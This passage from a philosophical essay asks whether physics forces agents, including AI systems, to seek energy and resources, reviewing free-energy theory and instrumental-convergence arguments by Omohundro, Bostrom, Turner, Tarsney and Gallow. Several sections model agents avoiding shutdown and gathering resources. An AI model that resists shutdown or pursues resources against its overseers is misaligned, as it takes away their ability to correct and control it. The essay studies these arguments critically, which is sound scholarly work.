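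All of these searches rely on step 2, so none of them tests it. If astronomers examined every star at every wavelength and found no waste heat, they would conclude that nobody there was using much power, rather than doubt the second law. We could infer almost nothing from this about what agents want, because astronomers would find the same thing whether there were no agents or a great many who wanted very little.

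## Whether a physical requirement is a need of the agent

Physics supports "this system requires energy". Steps 3 and 4 of the argument turn that into "this agent acts to get energy", which is a statement about behaviour. Some ordinary machines require energy but do not act to get it.

### Requirement, need and goal

A system's physical requirements depend on the period of time considered. A system requires something over a period if, without it, the system would stop working before the period ended. A person requires oxygen over the next ten minutes and food over the next six months.

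A need is a requirement that the system's own behaviour is organised to meet. We can test for one by interfering with the supply of what the system requires. The system has a need if it changes its behaviour in a way that tends to restore the supply or make it last longer, but only a requirement if it carries on as before until it stops working.

A goal is a result that an agent selects its actions to bring about. An agent can need something without having it as a goal. For example, a sleeper breathes harder when carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, without choosing to or knowing about carbon dioxide. An agent can also have a goal that it doesn't need to achieve, as with a paperclip maximiser that would run well without paperclips.

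A laptop requires electricity. When unplugged, it may dim its screen and save its memory before the battery dies, so it has a faint version of a need. But its owner can turn those routines off, and it will still require electricity. If the laptop then runs a chess program, it senses the board and selects moves in order to win, which makes it an agent by our definition, though a very limited one. None of its moves has anything to do with electricity. It is therefore an agent with a physical requirement and no matching need, so step 3 is false as a claim about every agent. A defender could count the owner, who plugs in the charger, as part of the system. That larger system does need power, but the owner is the part of it that acts to get power.

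Suppose next that two probes fall through the atmosphere of a distant planet, each with the same sealed battery and no way to gain more energy. The first runs all its instruments until the battery is flat, while the second monitors the voltage and switches off its camera to keep the radio going. Only the second has a need, and it differs from the first by a few lines of code. Even the second may save power only to send its data, in which case it will stop saving power once it has sent its last message.

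A parasite's need can look nothing like the physical requirement behind it. A tapeworm requires sugar, but it has no gut and absorbs food that its host has already digested. It needs to hold on to the wall of the intestine to get that sugar. Its chemical requirement for sugar therefore doesn't imply that it must hunt for food.

Some agents don't need to keep operating. If an agent's only goal is to finish a proof within an hour, and its battery lasts two hours, it has no reason to look for more power during that hour or to do anything afterwards. Step 2 concerns systems that *continue* to sense, compute and act, and the laws of physics don't require an agent to continue.

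An agent that seeks its own destruction may still have needs in the meantime. A program whose final goal is to delete every copy of itself needs power until the last copy is gone, and it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off while backups remained. Steps 3 and 4 hold for this agent until it succeeds. An observer who saw it guarding its power supply would probably conclude, wrongly, that it wanted to survive.

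### Information that keeps a system going

The test for a need interferes with what a system gets. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a more exact test that interferes with what it knows. They divide the world into a system and its environment and choose a period of time. At the start, the system's state *X*<sub>0</sub> carries some information about the environment's state *Y*<sub>0</sub>. They then imagine pairing systems with environments at random, which destroys this information but leaves everything else alone. Finally they let the real and the scrambled versions run, and compare the system's viability *V* at the end:

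$$\Delta V = V_{\text{actual}} - V_{\text{scrambled}}.$$

Viability measures how well a system keeps itself in states where it continues to exist. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define it as the negative of the entropy of the system's final state. Only a tiny share of the possible arrangements of a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium, so if the entropy is high enough that the atoms could be in almost any arrangement, the bacterium is very probably dead.

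Three of their examples show how the test works. If we swap rocks between fields and wait a year, the rocks last as long as they would have anyway. If we move hurricanes to other stretches of warm ocean under cool air, they look much the same an hour later. But if we move birds that have hidden food for the winter to a random part of the forest, many will starve. The birds' information about their surroundings helps keep them alive. A hurricane has no such information, even though, unlike a rock, it needs a large and constant flow of energy.

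To find out which part of the information matters, they scramble it selectively. A function *φ* lumps together some states of the environment, so that the system can no longer tell them apart. The amount of "semantic information" is the least information the system can keep without any change in its viability:

$$\mathcal{S} = \min_{\phi}\, I\big(X_0;\phi(Y_0)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{\phi} = V_{\text{actual}}.$$

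In their worked example, an agent stands in the middle of five places in a row. Food lies at one of the five, each equally likely, and the agent knows which, so it holds log<sub>2</sub> 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. It can eat anything within one place of itself, and if it goes too long without eating it dies, which in the model means falling into a state of high entropy. Food at places 2, 3 and 4 is already within reach, so the agent gains nothing by telling those three apart. It only has to know whether the food is near, at the far left or at the far right. That takes

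$$\tfrac{1}{5}\log_2 5 + \tfrac{1}{5}\log_2 5 + \tfrac{3}{5}\log_2 \tfrac{5}{3} \approx 1.37 \text{ bits}.$$

The remaining 0.95 bits are meaningless in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's sense. Scrambling all the information lowers the agent's viability after five steps by about 22 bits.

Such information can gain an agent far more energy than it takes to acquire. Suppose a hamburger containing a million joules is equally likely to be at either of two places, and the agent has time to visit only one. Knowing which one gains the agent half a million joules on average, while the least work needed to acquire that bit is only the Landauer bound.

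The measure detects an agent's needs but not its goals. If we scramble the chess program's information about the board, it will lose, but the laptop will run for just as long, so the measure gives that information a value of zero. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest treating agency as a matter of degree, so that the more semantic information a system has, the more it counts as an autonomous agent. By that standard the chess program hardly counts as an agent, and step 3 becomes nearly true by definition.

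Information can also have a negative value. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a mutant bacterium that senses the direction of food and swims away from it, and they say that it takes the wrong actions. Those actions are wrong if the goal is to stay alive, but the program whose goal is to delete itself should take actions that shorten its existence.

The result also depends on the scientist's choices, such as where to draw the boundary between agent and environment. A person with diabetes may wear an artificial pancreas, which measures blood sugar and delivers insulin. If the device counts as part of the environment, the information that keeps this person alive is information that the environment has about the person. The scientist also chooses the period over which to measure semantic information. The agent with a proof to finish could have a great deal of it over an hour and none over a day.

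Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function too, but they defend it by arguing that a system almost always has to stay in existence to do well by any other standard. That is probably true of most goals, but it makes survival a means to those goals, so we need to know something about an agent's goals before we can say that it needs to survive.

Even an agent that must feed itself may know much more than it needs to survive. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) describes a simulated forager whose sensor becomes steadily less reliable. The forager's lifetime hardly changes until its information falls below a certain threshold, after which each further loss shortens its life. Above that threshold, the forager's need to survive does not determine how it will use the surplus information.

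### Friston's free energy principle

Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave open whether a given system keeps itself going. The neuroscientist Karl Friston makes the bolder claim that anything that persists must act as if to stay within the states it expects. If he is right, step 3 might hold for everything that persists.

He begins from the fact that a living thing keeps returning to a small range of states. Lundh (2026), in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, reviews a textbook that Friston wrote with two colleagues, which gives the example of a fish that has to stay in water. Being in water is a probable state for a fish, and being on a riverbank is an improbable one. Friston calls the improbability of a sensation *s* its surprise, −ln *p*(*s*|*m*), where *m* is the creature's model of its world. Working this out directly would mean adding up every possible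 cause *x* of the sensation, which is usually impractical. A creature can instead keep down a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise:

$$F = -\ln p(s|m) + D\big[q(x)\,\|\,p(x|s,m)\big] \ \ge\ -\ln p(s|m).$$

Here *q* is the creature's current guess about the causes, and *D*, which is never negative, measures how far that guess is from the best one. *F* is the variational free energy, a statistical quantity rather than energy that can do work. A creature can reduce *F* by perception, which improves the guess, or by action, which changes the sensation, as when someone who is too hot opens a window.

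"Model" and "expect" have very broad meanings here. The model includes the creature's body, so the range of colours an eye can detect counts as an assumption about light. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2024) goes further, saying that everything that exists can be described as gathering evidence for its own existence, "from rocks to rockstars". But a rock does nothing to remain a rock, so if the principle covers rocks, acting "as if" to stay within expected states cannot be the same as having a need.

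### The dark room and the tautology

Critics have long asked why living things don't find a dark, quiet room and stay in it, if they avoid surprise. Peter Godfrey-Smith raised the objection again in a recent book, which Lundh quotes. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents its discussion of the objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

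Friston replies to the critics that the principle concerns *H*(*s*|*m*), the average surprise given the creature's model, whereas a dark room reduces *H*(*s*), the variety of the creature's sensations. An animal that expects daylight, food and company would find the dark room very surprising and would leave. Animals that live in caves have models that lead them to expect the dark. Lundh reports another of Friston's replies, that people who enter a dark room turn on the light because doing so reduces their uncertainty.

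These replies answer the objection, but they make the principle less useful to the argument from physical needs, because what an agent does to reduce surprise now depends on its model. Thornton, the information theorist, imagines four camera robots at a football match. All four try to reduce surprise, and all four have a patch of pink in one corner of the picture. The first, which judges colours by what solid objects usually look like, crashes into a barrier while trying to see the patch more sharply. The second finds blobs normal and does nothing. The third finds smooth colour improbable and wanders until it discovers a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth knows about football and elephants, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees.

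Friston answers that only one of the robots would have the lowest average free energy, and that selection would favour it. The philosopher Clark objects that someone must first specify a way of life and a period over which to take the average. A wood contains many kinds of animal, and each avoids for a time the states that would kill it. The free energy principle therefore permits very different agents, even among survivors. The robot that admires the flag would do as well as any other if nobody turned off the building's power.

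Thornton and Clark also suspect that "reduce surprise and live longer" is a tautology. Friston admits that part of it is ("Dark-Room agents can only exist if they can exist") and compares this with the circularity people find in natural selection. He denies that the whole principle is empty, because the bound on surprise explains how creatures avoid surprise, through some form of perceptual inference. He also compares the principle to that of least action in mechanics, which does not by itself determine the path of a planet. The comparison seems fair. As *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) notes, the equations of motion follow once a physicist specifies the action. An agent's behaviour might likewise follow once someone specified its model, but the model contains the preferences we wanted to know about.

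### The dispute over Markov blankets

Friston's mathematics needs a boundary between a thing and its surroundings. He uses a Markov blanket, a set of states *b* such that, once we know *b*, the inside *μ* and the outside *η* tell us nothing more about each other:

$$p(\mu,\eta\,|\,b) = p(\mu\,|\,b)\,p(\eta\,|\,b).$$

The skin is a rough example, since the temperature of the air affects the internal organs only by way of the skin.

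Some of the objections are technical. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, show that different papers define the blanket in non-equivalent ways, and they give a counterexample to the original form of the central lemma. They add that this does not conclusively rule out the general idea. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* lists further conditions, including that the system's next state must depend only on its present one and that the noise must be of a particular simple kind. Brains may not meet these conditions.

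Defenders reply that suitable blankets are rare in small systems but present in essentially all large ones (*On Bayesian Mechanics*, 2022). Critics have also pointed to things that constantly exchange matter with their surroundings, such as a candle flame. In response, *One person's modus ponens* (2022) suggests "soft" blankets, which are not completely sealed, and *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) proposes blankets that move and change.

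If these repairs work, they create a different problem for using the principle to support step 3, because the more systems the principle covers, the less informative it is about agents in particular. A candle has a requirement but no need, so a definition of a blanket loose enough to include its flame won't distinguish things with needs from things that merely have requirements.

Kathryn Nave of the University of Edinburgh also thinks the principle is an inadequate account of living things. She prefers an idea called constraint closure, according to The Transmitter's *Is our intelligence rooted in how living organisms are organized?* A constraint is a part that channels a flow of energy, such as a membrane or an enzyme, and closure means that these parts depend on one another for their upkeep. A cell has closure but a laptop does not, because no part of a laptop makes any other part. This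 is a promising account of why organisms have needs, but it would not imply that an agent built and maintained by someone else has them.

### The persistence filter

A simpler reason to expect agents to look after themselves is that those that fail to do so disappear, so the agents we observe are the ones that have survived.

Suppose that each year one agent appears that maintains itself and lasts a million years, along with a thousand agents that do not maintain themselves and last one year. After a few million years, the number of each kind in existence will be roughly the number that appear each year multiplied by how many years each one lasts, which gives about a million of the first kind and a thousand of the second. An agent picked at random from those in existence would then have a 99.9 per cent chance of being one that maintains itself, even though 99.9 per cent of all the agents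 that had ever existed would be of the other kind.

The filter therefore concerns only which agents we are likely to observe, so it cannot establish step 3, which is about every agent. The short-lived agents were just as possible as the others, and in this example far more common. If we find that an unknown agent has kept a star dim for ten thousand years, we can reasonably expect it to have some way of repairing its collectors, but we could not have inferred this merely from its being an agent.

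Even as a claim about observation, the filter has exceptions. It favours whatever lasts, and some things last because they are durable, as rocks are, or because something else repairs them. It also hasn't had time to act on a machine that an engineer switched on this morning, so the machine's existence is evidence of the engineer's abilities rather than its own. The filter doesn't select for a wish to survive, either. A creature that repaired its shelter purely because it liked the pattern would be as likely to survive as one that did so because it feared the cold.

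### Needs by definition

Berezin (2019), in *Solving the Fermi paradox without assumptions*, tries to derive energy-seeking from the concept of an agent alone. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations, given how much time they have had to spread. Berezin starts from three definitions. Erwin Schrödinger defines a system as alive if it can maintain or lower its own entropy by raising that of its surroundings. Alexander Wissner-Gross defines a system as intelligent if its actions aim to maximise its future freedom of action. The third definition is Friston's. Berezin argues that the three are equivalent on the scales that matter for the paradox, and calls anything that satisfies them an agent.

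To get from the first definition to the second, he notes that a living system uses up energy, so it must either die when its store runs out or seek more. He then equates seeking energy for long enough with maximising future freedom. But he drops the possibility that the system dies, which is what happens to the probe with the sealed battery. A system that seeks enough energy for its upkeep and then stops also satisfies Schrödinger's definition without maximising anything.

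Berezin then argues that because every action uses fuel, agents who maximise their freedom must hoard as much as possible. Wealth concentrates in the hands of one agent, who stores it in a compact sphere to make it easier to defend, and the hoard eventually collapses into a black hole. The hoarding follows from the word "maximising" in his second definition, and no law of thermodynamics requires agents to maximise their freedom. His conclusion therefore covers only agents who do. He also allows that a few civilisations might overcome their economic incentives, which is hard to reconcile with a definition on which all their members seek as much freedom of action as they can get.

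A recent forum post, by contrast, leaves agents out. It argues that something like the instrumental goals usually attributed to clever planners, such as self-preservation and gathering resources, appears in any system that lasts by maintaining itself. The argument uses constructor theory, an approach by David Deutsch and Chiara Marletto that describes physics in terms of which transformations are possible and which are not. A self-maintaining system must carry a recipe for its own repair that it can copy accurately. It must take in resources and expel waste. Whatever does the repairs also wears out, so something must shield, mend or replace it if the system is to outlast it. Bacteria meet all these conditions without planning.

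The post distinguishes the claim that a system has these features from the claim that it will pursue them strategically, for example by resisting people who try to switch it off. It concludes that persistence does not imply strategy, which seems right. Its claim that physics forces the "drives" themselves is less convincing. Physics forces these features only on systems that outlast their own parts through upkeep, and the proofs rest on a theory that many physicists regard as untested. The post also treats the stored recipe as a basic form of keeping one's goals intact, but a recipe that is always copied perfectly could still build an agent whose goals change every day.

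The recipe, the resources and the repairs need not all belong to one machine. The post suggests that today's AI systems and the people who run them already form a self-maintaining system in which people do much of the upkeep, like the laptop and its owner on a larger scale. To show that the machine itself would act to secure its power, we would have to show that its goals gave it a reason to.

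## Resources as a means to most goals

An agent that places no value on its own survival may still have reason to secure its power supply, because it can do little towards any goal without power. This gives defenders of step 4 a second argument, which doesn't depend on showing that agents maintain themselves. They need to show only that energy, matter and time are useful enough for most goals that most agents will pursue them. Philosophers use the term instrumental convergence for the general idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals.

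### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's five goals

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies. A system that seeks a goal will try to understand how it works and improve itself, since a better version would achieve more. It will then make its goals precise by writing them as a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the system prefers. It will guard that function against tampering, protect itself from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, meaning only that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. In a talk on the same subject, he went further and claimed that almost every sufficiently powerful system would converge on one particular architecture.

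Bostrom thinks the word "drive" suggests an urge that the agent might struggle to resist. He points out that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, though most people find it useful. He instead calls something a convergent instrumental goal if having it would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such things, and he lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning and knowledge, better technology, and resources.

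He admits exceptions to most of these. A program that can copy itself may not care about any particular copy. An agent might deliberately change its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. An agent with reliable advisers may have little use for knowledge of its own. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its brain.

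Bostrom argues that even an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet could have reason to gather resources from other stars. It could use the matter to build computers that work out how best to run the planet, or to build defences around it. If the agent can make a probe that copies itself, it needs to launch only one, and the rest of the expansion takes almost no further effort. Even a small benefit might then justify the launch.

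### One outcome or a choice of three

A small example shows how to predict a choice without knowing the goal behind it. An agent can go left, which leads to outcome A, or right, where it can choose freely among B, C and D. We know nothing about its preferences, so we treat all 24 rankings of the four outcomes as equally likely. The agent goes left only if A is its favourite, which happens in 6 of the 24 rankings, so it goes right with probability 3/4. With *n* outcomes on the right, the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1).

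Now let A be the outcome in which the agent is switched off, and let B, C and D be things it could do if it stayed on. The agent avoids being switched off three times out of four, even though we haven't assumed that it wants to survive.

So far going right has cost nothing. To include a cost we need to know how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another, as well as the order. Suppose the utility of each outcome is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that going right costs *c*. If A is worth *a*, the agent goes right when the best of the other three is worth more than *v* = *a* + *c*. All three fall below *v* with probability *v*<sup>3</sup>, so the probability of going right is

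$$P = \int_c^1 (1 - v^3)\,dv = \frac{3}{4} - c + \frac{c^4}{4}.$$

With a penalty of 0.25, a quarter of the distance between the worst possible outcome and the best, the probability falls to almost exactly one half. With a penalty of 0.5, it falls to 27 per cent, so the agent is more likely to go left.

Risk has a similar effect. If going right has a probability *p* of leaving the agent with something worth 0, the probability that the agent goes right is ¾(1 − *p*), which falls to one half when *p* is one third. Delay works the same way. An agent that values a delayed result at two thirds of an immediate one is equally likely to go either way. An agent that cares only about the next hour will never go right if it must wait two hours to pick, unless it likes the wait itself.

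These figures also depend on how the utilities are spread. If all four lay within a tenth of the scale, a penalty of 0.1 for going right would stop the agent from ever doing so. The original 3/4 also depends on how we count outcomes. If B, C and D are three shades of blue and the agent does not care about shades, it has only two outcomes to rank, A and blue, and the probability of going right is 1/2. We cannot tell from physics how many outcomes an unknown agent would distinguish.

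### Regions and cheap lunches

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model resources explicitly. They divide a universe into regions, each in some state. At every time step the agent chooses an action for each region, and the action determines the region's next state. The agent also has a stock of resources, which it divides among the regions. Some actions are available only in a region that has received the right resources, and an action may use up resources, preserve them or produce new ones. A resource can be energy, matter, a technology, or whatever an agent needs before it can travel to a distant region.

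The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and follows whichever feasible plan gives the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if it values every state of that region equally. In that case, it would act there only to get something it could use elsewhere.

Some actions return more resources than they take, as when solar panels eventually produce more energy than was needed to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a series of actions a "cheap lunch" if it needs some resources to begin with, never loses any, and at some point yields new ones. A "free lunch" is the same except that it needs no resources to begin with.

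Their first theorem is that if a cheap lunch uses only resources that some optimal plan leaves idle, then at least one optimal plan includes the lunch. The agent may therefore gather resources from a region it does not care about, but it might do equally well without them. The second theorem gives a condition under which it must gather them. Let *u* be the highest total value the agent can achieve elsewhere without anything from region *i*. If resources from a cheap lunch in *i* would make possible a plan *b* whose total value elsewhere, *U*(*b*), is greater than *u*, then every optimal plan takes new resources from *i*. This is because an indifferent agent gives region *i* the same value whatever happens there. That value cancels out when plans are compared, so any plan that takes nothing from *i* does worse than *b*.

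The third theorem covers an agent that cares a little about region *i*. If the difference between the best and worst states of the region is worth at most Δ*u*<sub>*i*</sub> to it, the result still holds as long as

$$U(b) > u + \Delta u_i.$$

They illustrate this with a toy "Bit Universe", in which each region is a string of 0s, 1s and Xs. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible, and may value 1s in some regions more than in others.

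In a simple example, an agent can act on two regions of four symbols each. It wants as many 1s as possible in region *g*, which starts as 0000, and is indifferent to region *h*, which starts as 1111. If it leaves *h* alone, it must burn two symbols in *g* to get the energy to change the other two, so it ends with two 1s. If it burns all of *h*, it can turn *g* into 1111. Every optimal plan therefore takes energy from *h*.

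Now suppose the agent also values each 1 in *h*, at *w* times the value of a 1 in *g*. Stripping *h* completely gains two 1s in *g* and loses 4*w*, so the agent does this only if *w* is below one half. Above that, it leaves *h* as it is. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that the agent in their toy model does not leave region *h* alone, whatever its values, but it does leave *h* alone if the region is already as the agent wants it.

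Several assumptions carry the result:

- The agent always finds the best plan, so it effectively knows everything about its world. The model does not cover agents that rely on rules of thumb, or that settle for the first plan that is good enough, as the economist Herbert Simon suggested in 1956. (Benson-Tilsen and Soares remark that such an agent might still settle for building a maximiser to do its work.)
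- Only the final state counts, so a delay costs the agent nothing and it cannot dislike the process of gathering.
- There is always something left to improve. If region *g* had started as 1111, energy from *h* would have been useless, and the second theorem would not have applied.
- The agent stands outside the physics of its universe, which makes it awkward to use the model to study self-preservation. They can represent death only by a special rule that takes away the agent's useful actions.

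Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer people who think a powerful agent would ignore the Earth because there is so much more energy elsewhere. The agent could use the richer sources and still have reason to use the Earth's. Sunlight delivers about 10<sup>7</sup> joules a day to each square metre of land, and the agent would decline it only if it would lose more than it gained by collecting it, or if it cared how the land looked. This is correct for the kind of agent they describe. Whether some other agent would gain more than it lost depends on what that agent counts as a loss.

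### Rewards in a different order

Turner and colleagues (2021) reach a similar result without mentioning resources. Thorstad (2026) explains their model in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The agent moves forever through a finite network of states and collects a reward in each, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose that action A leads to one part of the network and action B to another, and that the agent can't reach either part in any other way. Suppose also that A's part contains a copy of B's, meaning the same pattern of possible journeys through different states. Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards and reassign them among the states in every possible order. They prove that at least as many of these orders favour A as favour B.

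In the paper's example, the agent can enter one of two small rooms or shut down. In either room it can keep moving between states, but after shutting down it stays in a single state for ever. At least as many orders therefore favour entering a room as favour shutting down. This extends the result about choosing between left and right to agents that never reach a final outcome.

### Three grades of convergence

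In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) objects that these theorems assume too much about the agent's situation or the form of its goals to show that anything is useful for most goals in most situations. He uses a more general model, a tree of choices and chance events that ends in a finite number of outcomes. At any point in the tree, the agent can still bring about certain lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome. The agent has more power when it can bring about more lotteries.

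Tarsney's agent maximises expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. We don't know what the agent wants, so we treat its utility function as random, subject only to three conditions. Swapping the utilities of any outcomes must leave the probability distribution over utility functions unchanged, no region of possible utility functions may have zero probability, and the agent must, with probability 1, prefer some outcomes to others.

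He then defines three grades of convergence. Suppose an agent must choose between two positions, and some measure of power ranks the first above the second. Power in that sense is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the first position, *strictly* convergent if it is always more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent if it is certain to. Which grade applies depends on what we mean by more power:

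| The first position has more power if… | A random agent is… | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| it offers every lottery that the second does, and others | more likely to choose it | strict |
| every lottery in the second lies in the interior of the range it offers | certain to choose it | absolute |
| it offers a copy of every lottery in the second, with the outcomes relabelled, and others | at least as likely to choose it | weak |
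| those relabelled copies lie in the interior of the range it offers | more likely to choose it | strict |

The certainty in the second row arises because the stronger position lets the agent improve on its favourite lottery in the weaker one. If that favourite lies in the interior of the stronger position's range, the stronger position also offers a lottery with slightly more chance of something the agent likes and slightly less of something it likes less. Any agent with preferences will want that lottery, and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. Money or energy might give this kind of power if it improved the agent's chances at whatever it tried to do, though Tarsney grants that this involves quite a bit of idealisation.

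He argues that survival falls at least under the first row. A dead agent can bring about only one lottery, which it could also have brought about by staying alive and doing nothing. Free information never reduces an agent's power either, because the agent can ignore what it learns.

The agent that had to go left or right has only the power described in the third row, since going right replaces A with other outcomes. For such an agent, Tarsney's theorem guarantees only even odds, although we calculated 3/4. The guarantee is weak because sometimes the only agents who want the extra lotteries would have chosen that position anyway. His counterexample has three outcomes. One path gives them probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and the other offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). An agent that prefers the first outcome to the second takes the first path, and one with the opposite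 preference takes the second. These preferences are equally likely, so the extra lottery on the second path doesn't change the odds.

### Defences or a search

In most real choices, each option makes some things possible and rules out others. Tarsney proves that we cannot give every position a score for power and use those scores to determine which of two options a random agent would be more likely to take.

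His proof uses two options that work for any number of outcomes. With four outcomes, the first option lets the agent eliminate one, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The second lets the agent raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 1 for three of the outcomes and 0 for the fourth, expects a utility of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second, so it chooses the first and eliminates the fourth outcome. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, expects 1/3 from the first option and 1/2 from the second, so it chooses the second.

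Both agents fit what we assumed when we called an agent random, or come as close to it as one likes. A population made up almost entirely of one kind would nearly always choose the first option, and a population of the other kind would nearly always choose the second. To predict the choice, we need to know which kind is more common, which is a fact about their goals. Suppose the agent at the dimmed star can use its power either for defences against a few disasters or to search for something very rare. Both are forms of power, so knowing that the agent wants power would not tell us which it would choose.

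An agent's choice is easier to predict when one option offers nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. No position offers an agent more than that, so most agents will be tempted by it unless they already expect something very good or would have to give up a great deal to get it. Tarsney thinks we may be able to learn relatively little from convergence about agents in a world like ours, where many others also hold power and seeking it is risky and means giving up other things people want, such as a quiet private life.

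### Useful to have, but not worth getting

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom's definition has a gap, because agents won't necessarily be likely to pursue resources just because resources would be valuable to have. Being a billionaire would help Gallow, but he isn't trying to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. To predict whether an agent will pursue resources, we also need to know what it would give up, how likely it is to fail, and what else it could do instead.

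A common reply is that a superintelligence could acquire resources at so little cost that it would go after them anyway. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent does not want, so calling its costs low assumes something about its desires. This seems right about costs the agent cares about, such as delay, but less convincing about the energy a project consumes, which better technology can reduce. Even so, an agent that has another use for the energy, or prefers to leave a planet untouched, will still lose something it wants.

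Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are a random sample of all possible desires. He proves that, for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each over the other. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, she has no reason to stop and gather resources, since that would delay the milk. Nobody denies that such goals exist, and Gallow himself says that their existence does not count against a claim about what is likely.

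He therefore asks whether any kind of act is more likely than chance would suggest. He finds that Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to luck, preserve her desires, or give her more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. Having more choices later can coincide with survival, as it did in our example where A meant being switched off, but it doesn't have to.

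Gallow and Tarsney seem to disagree about survival, perhaps because they differ on what counts as an outcome. Tarsney supposes that a living agent could get the same lottery over outcomes as a dead one by sitting still. That is true only if the agent does not care whether it is idle or dead. Gallow's agent, Sia, can have desires about any feature of the world, which could include whether she is in it. If so, a world with an idle Sia and a world without her are different outcomes, and she might prefer either.

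A second objection is that it is trivial to call power valuable. Gallow observes that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then power is valuable in the same sense as free birthday candles, which nobody expects superintelligent machines to collect. Tarsney concedes that his first two results are elementary, but replies that they are still informative because they apply to survival and information and imply that some agents will take risks for the sake of power.

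Gallow supports only one item on Bostrom's list, preserving one's goals, and that item has critics too. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that abandoning a goal does not by itself make an agent irrational about means. Gallow also gives an example in which changing goals is the best means. Sia wants only to push the left-hand button as often as possible, but each push makes her want to push only the right-hand one, and pushing that changes her back. If she protected her present goal, she could never push the left-hand button. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more general difficulty. Any argument like Bostrom's needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and the paper casts doubt on whether the existing accounts can support the more alarming conclusions that people draw from convergence.

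### How much an agent would take

Thorstad also makes Gallow's distinction and adds one about degree. He is happy to receive his monthly salary, and money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Of the people who want some power, very few want it over the whole world. So even if we could show that most agents pursue resources, it would not follow that they pursue them without limit.

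Bostrom argues that even a modest goal can give an agent reason to keep using resources. Suppose an agent wants exactly 32 paperclips and has made them. It can't be perfectly certain that it counted correctly, so it may use more resources to check, and then to check again. If nothing else matters to it and checking has no drawbacks, it never has a reason to stop.

This reply depends largely on two conditions: the agent has only one goal, and it has nothing to lose. Suppose the chance of a mistake is one in a thousand at first, and each check halves it. After twenty checks the chance is below one in a billion, so the next check is worth less than a billionth as much as the original goal. Any other preference, however slight, could outweigh that, so an agent with even a faint preference for leaving the stars undisturbed would soon stop checking. The example shows that a modest goal does not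 guarantee modest consumption, but consumption is unlimited only when both conditions hold.

Bostrom also argues that caring less about the distant future would not by itself make an agent stop expanding at some point. When the agent plans a probe for a hundred million years from now, it discounts the resources the probe would use as heavily as the benefit, so the comparison comes out the same as it would today. The discounting does not cancel over the time between launch and return, however. An agent that halves the value of everything each year would need a probe that takes ten years to return about a thousand times the resources it used. If the agent would not launch that probe today, it will not launch it later either. Bostrom allows that rivals could also stop the expansion, since an agent that starts late may find that others have taken everything within reach.

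Thorstad also objects to Turner and colleagues' method of counting options. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent might, for example, count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so by the theorem at least as many orders of the rewards favour entering Dreamland as favour a room. Accepting this result implies that most agents would be easy to lure away from anything important. Alternatively, one could say that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with that answer, but it means we cannot predict what an agent will do by counting states until we know which differences matter to it. The example of the three shades of blue raised the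 same problem on a smaller scale.

He also doubts that reordering an agent's values tells us much about the agent. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. One can write down the opposite preference, but that does not mean he could easily have had it. His values have a history, as do those of a trained machine. Tarsney agrees that he himself has given no reason to think the goals of real AI systems are close to random.

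The objection has less force against someone trying to predict a completely unknown agent. Thorstad knows much about how people and language models acquire their values, but astronomers would know nothing comparable about the agent at the star, so random goals might be a fair way to represent their ignorance. Tarsney uses the same idea to answer the worry that an agent might have scruples and dislike seeking power for its own sake. This possibility means that no instrumental goal is absolutely convergent. But if we know nothing about the agent, it is just as likely to enjoy seeking power, so on balance it might still favour having more.

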